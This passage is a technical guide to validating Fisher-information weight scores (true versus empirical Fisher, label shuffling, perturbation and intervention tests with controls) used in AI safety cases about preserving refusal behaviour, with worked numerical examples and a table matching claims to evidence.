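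The reader should then check whether the code squares each example's gradient or a whole batch's, how many examples it uses, and whether it sums or averages over them. In curvlinops, the matrix is divided by the number of examples only if the loss takes the mean. With 10,000 examples, a loss that takes the sum therefore gives a matrix 10,000 times larger, and the same damping constant is 10,000 times weaker relative to it.

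Some mistakes are hard to see in the code. With its default settings, curvlinops' K-FAC gives wrong results without an error message if the network uses the same layer twice in one pass. An inverted condition can swap sampled and given labels. Padding added to short texts can count as data and dilute the average.

A developer can check whether code meant to compute the true Fisher is using the dataset's labels by shuffling those labels and recomputing the scores with the same inputs and random seed. The true Fisher doesn't depend on the dataset's labels, so if the scores change, the code is using them. For a language model, the test must change only the labels passed to the loss, because changing the text would also change the inputs.

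Another test is to run the code on a model with a known answer. The curvlinops manual does this for a linear model with squared error, whose Hessian depends only on the inputs. Dangel and colleagues' PyTorch code for the Hessian, GGN, Fisher and empirical Fisher can serve as a reference on small networks. These tests can show which matrix the code computes, but not whether using a different one would have changed the conclusion.

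### Recompute with labels from the model

To measure the effect of the labels, a developer can recompute the scores with labels sampled from the model and keep everything else the same. The developer then needs to compare both the rankings and the totals. Suppose one weight acts on examples where the model is overconfident, another acts on examples where it is underconfident, and both have inputs of 1.

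| | p | Labels that agree | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.99 | 90% | 0.0099 | 0.0981 |
| Second weight | 0.9 | 100% | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.0999 | 0.1081 |

The totals differ by only 8%, but the rankings are opposite. The second weight's score is about nine times the first's under the true Fisher, but about a tenth of the first's under the empirical Fisher.

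A rank correlation over the whole network can also be misleading. If typical scores differ greatly between layers, the scores from two matrices can correlate well just because the same layers score high in both. It is more useful to compare rankings within each layer and to count how many weights score above the safety tool's cut-off under both matrices. If the tool selects the top 1% of weights, two unrelated rankings would share about 1% of their selections by chance.

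For a very confident model, close agreement may only mean that the sample contained no unlikely labels. A developer can avoid this with importance sampling, which draws unlikely labels more often and then corrects for it. The correction multiplies each squared gradient by the label's probability under the model and divides it by the label's probability of being drawn. With 1,000 labels in the two-class model at p = 0.999, drawing the two labels equally often cuts the typical error from 100% to about 3%.

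If the two versions agree, the choice of labels probably matters little for this network and these inputs. Both could still be wrong, for example because both keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

### Repeat the estimate and compare it with unrelated text

A score should not depend much on the random draw that produced it. To test this, the developer has to change the seed and should also draw new inputs. Running the same script twice may not test it, because the curvlinops library uses a fixed default seed and draws the same labels each time.

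If two runs with the same seed give different results, the cause may be numerical. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes models whose gradient for one example depends on which other examples are in the batch, because fast implementations of attention are not fully deterministic. Bergson includes a diagnostic that detects this problem and identifies the settings that fix it.

Using four times as many examples should roughly halve the spread between seeds, but it won't remove the empirical Fisher's bias. In the previous comparison, the gap between scores from given labels and scores from sampled labels matters only if it is clearly larger than the gap between scores from two sets of sampled labels.

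Claims that a behaviour depends on only a few directions need two further tests. The first is to add more examples, because the rank can't exceed the number of examples. If the gradients lie in ten directions, the effective rank will level off near ten. If it keeps rising, the sample size was limiting it.

The second check is to build the same matrix from unrelated text, with the same number of examples and similar lengths. If the original matrix came from stock refusals, for example, the unrelated text could be stock greetings. The comparison should cover the leading directions as well as the steepness of the spectrum, because both texts may depend on directions that the model uses for almost all text.

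### Perturb the weights

These checks don't show whether the score predicts the model's behavior. To test that, a developer can make a small change d to some weights, measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, and compare it with the Fisher's estimate, ½dᵀFd.

In the two-class model at p = 0.99, the raw score (logit) is 4.595. Lowering it by 0.5 reduces the probability to 0.9836, so the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

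0.99 × log(0.99/0.9836) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.0164) ≈ 0.00147

The true Fisher predicts ½ × 0.0099 × 0.5² = 0.00124. The empirical Fisher, when every label is correct, predicts ½ × 0.0001 × 0.5² = 0.0000125, which is about 117 times too small. The table shows the same calculation for other changes.

| Change in the logit | Measured KL divergence | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0000512 | 0.0000495 | 0.0000005 |
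| −0.5 | 0.00147 | 0.00124 | 0.0000125 |
| +0.5 | 0.00106 | 0.00124 | 0.0000125 |
| −2 | 0.0419 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |

The true Fisher's error at −0.5 comes from the step size, and it shrinks from 18% to about 3% with a step of 0.1. The empirical Fisher's prediction settles at 99 times too small as the step shrinks. Repeating the test with smaller steps therefore shows whether an error comes from the matrix or from the step size. Averaging the results for +0.5 and −0.5 also helps, because the third-order errors cancel. The average is 0.00126, within 2% of the true Fisher's prediction.

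The test must measure the change in the predictions rather than the change in the loss. If the correct label has probability p = 0.99 and the logit falls by 0.5, the loss on that label rises by 0.0065. This is more than four times the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, because the loss still has a slope at p = 0.99.

For a language model, the developer runs the original and the changed model on the same text and averages the KL divergence between their predictions over token positions. This needs no gradients. Each forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so the measurement includes the unlikely tokens that a sampled estimate can miss. Measuring very small changes requires high numerical precision, because common 16-bit formats may round them away.

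Testing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, but a developer can test them in groups. The developer moves every weight in a group by the same small amount c, up or down at random, and measures the KL divergence between the original and changed models' outputs. Averaged over many random choices of sign, this divergence is about ½c² times the sum of the group's diagonal entries in the true Fisher. Comparing a high-scoring group with a low-scoring one shows whether the ranking reflects sensitivity.

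This average can hide interactions between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. The average then matches the diagonal's prediction, but the KL divergence is twice that prediction for equal changes in the same direction and zero for equal changes in opposite directions. The developer should therefore also test the changes that matter in practice, such as the update from a fine-tuning run.

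The test is less informative for methods that invert the matrix. Parameter changes along flat directions barely affect the output, so the test can easily miss a large relative error there, which inversion then magnifies. A developer using influence functions should deliberately perturb the parameters along some flat directions, using larger steps to make the effect measurable.

A KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, including harmless changes of wording. If the claim is about refusals, the developer also needs to record how the probability of refusing changes.

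### Intervene on the weights or the data

To show that high-scoring weights produce a behaviour, a developer has to protect them, remove them or retrain the model, and see what happens to the behaviour. The result means little without a control, because removing 5% of a network's weights may damage refusals regardless of which weights are removed.

The simplest control is a random set with the same number of weights in each layer. The changes made to the two sets should also be equally large. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, so if the high-scoring weights are three times as large as the random ones, removing them makes a squared change nine times as large. Comparing the selected set with 19 random sets gives a rough significance test, since the selected set would do the most damage when removed only one time in 20 by chance.

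The developer should also measure abilities other than refusal. If removing a set of weights damages arithmetic as much as it damages refusals, those weights are important, but not specifically for safety. When the test freezes weights during fine-tuning, the models being compared must learn the new task equally well, because a model that learns less of the new task usually forgets less of what it already knew.

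A test of Fisher-based grouping shows how much controls can reveal. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, studied a method that splits a network's weights into small components and groups those that belong to the same mechanism. Mayner registered in advance the prediction that grouping components by their Fisher gradients would work better than grouping them by coactivation, which means whether they matter on the same inputs. Mayner also required the coactivation baseline to reach a minimum score, so that Fisher could not look better just because the baseline was broken.

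Grouping by coactivation scored 0.99 against the known mechanisms of 20 small networks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by Fisher scored −0.01, and a shuffled control scored almost zero, so the Fisher grouping contained no more usable information than a random one. Fisher did better, at 0.36, on 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation failed.

Mayner then removed groups of components from a language model with 67 million weights. In both behaviours tested, removing the groups found with K-FAC lowered the target token's log-probability by about 8 less than removing those found with coactivation. Removing the K-FAC groups also disturbed unrelated text less, which would have looked like an advantage if the experiment had measured only side effects. These results concern using the Fisher to group components, so they don't refute its use as a measure of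 sensitivity.

For data attribution, the equivalent intervention is to retrain without the suspect examples and compare the result with retraining after random removals. Bergson can automate the retraining and score the predictions. For models too large to retrain many times, Quirke and colleagues provide a substitute that tests whether a method retrieves the training facts from which an answer logically follows. Successful retrieval is weaker evidence than retraining that those facts caused the answer.

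### Match the check to the claim

How much checking a score needs depends on what the safety case claims. Some methods use the Fisher only as a heuristic, and developers tune them until the results are good. Such a method can work even with a poor estimate of the Fisher, as several forms of EWC do, so its safety case should rest on testing the outcome with prompts that were not used for tuning. Even if none of 500 new prompts produces a harmful answer, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

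Claims about what a score measures can't be justified by good outcomes in this way. Kunstner and colleagues worry more that the empirical Fisher will lead to wrong conclusions about networks than that it will lead to poor optimisation.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The matrix is the true Fisher | Reading the code, shuffling the labels and testing a known case |
| The ranking doesn't depend on the labels or the sample | Recomputing with sampled labels, new seeds and new inputs |
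| Refusals depend on unusually few directions | Larger samples and a comparison with unrelated text |
| The score measures how sensitive the outputs are to a weight | Perturbation, or an intervention with controls |
| These weights produce refusals | An intervention with random weights and equal-sized changes |
| This method preserves refusals | Outcome tests on new prompts, including attacks |
| These documents caused the behaviour | Retraining with and without them, against random removals |

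An accurate ranking isn't enough to support a claim about the size of an effect. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the predicted effects of removing groups of examples correlated well with the actual effects but could be far off in size. A high rank correlation can help a developer choose which documents to remove, but it can't support a claim that removing them will bring the rate of harmful answers below 1%.

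A safety case also has to be kept up to date. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in other industries maintain it from the start of development until the system is retired. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic formality. A Fisher score describes one set of weights, so it needs to be recomputed after each further round of training.

### What a paper should report

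van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly where possible, and saving time by using fewer examples before taking any other shortcut. That advice suits classifiers with few classes. For a language model, which usually requires sampling, a sufficient description could be as short as this:

> We computed the diagonal of the true Fisher at the final weights on 2,000 harmful prompts. For each prompt we sampled four replies from the model's unmodified probabilities, and squared the gradient of each reply's summed log-probability separately.

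A reader could reproduce that matrix and would know that long replies count for more than short ones. A paper that uses given labels should also report who wrote them and what probability the model assigns to them, because that probability indicates how small the residuals are. Any paper should also report the damping or penalty strength, the range of values tried, and the test used to choose among them.

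The paper should also give the variation between seeds and, for any claim about sensitivity, the measured and predicted changes side by side.

### How far does a local score reach?

A Fisher score can pass every test that uses small changes and still be wrong for a large one. In the two-class model, the true Fisher understates the change in the model's output by a factor of two when the logit falls by 2 and by a factor of six when it falls by 4.6, and fine-tuning can easily cause shifts that large.

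A developer can find how large an update the score covers by applying a tenth of a real fine-tuning update, then half, then all of it, and measuring the KL divergence each time. The safety case can then state that limit. For larger updates, the developer has to test the updated model itself.

The score also measures importance only for the prompts used to compute it. Weights that hardly affect refusals of direct requests in English may matter a great deal for requests in another language or for jailbreaks, and testing on the original prompts would not reveal this.
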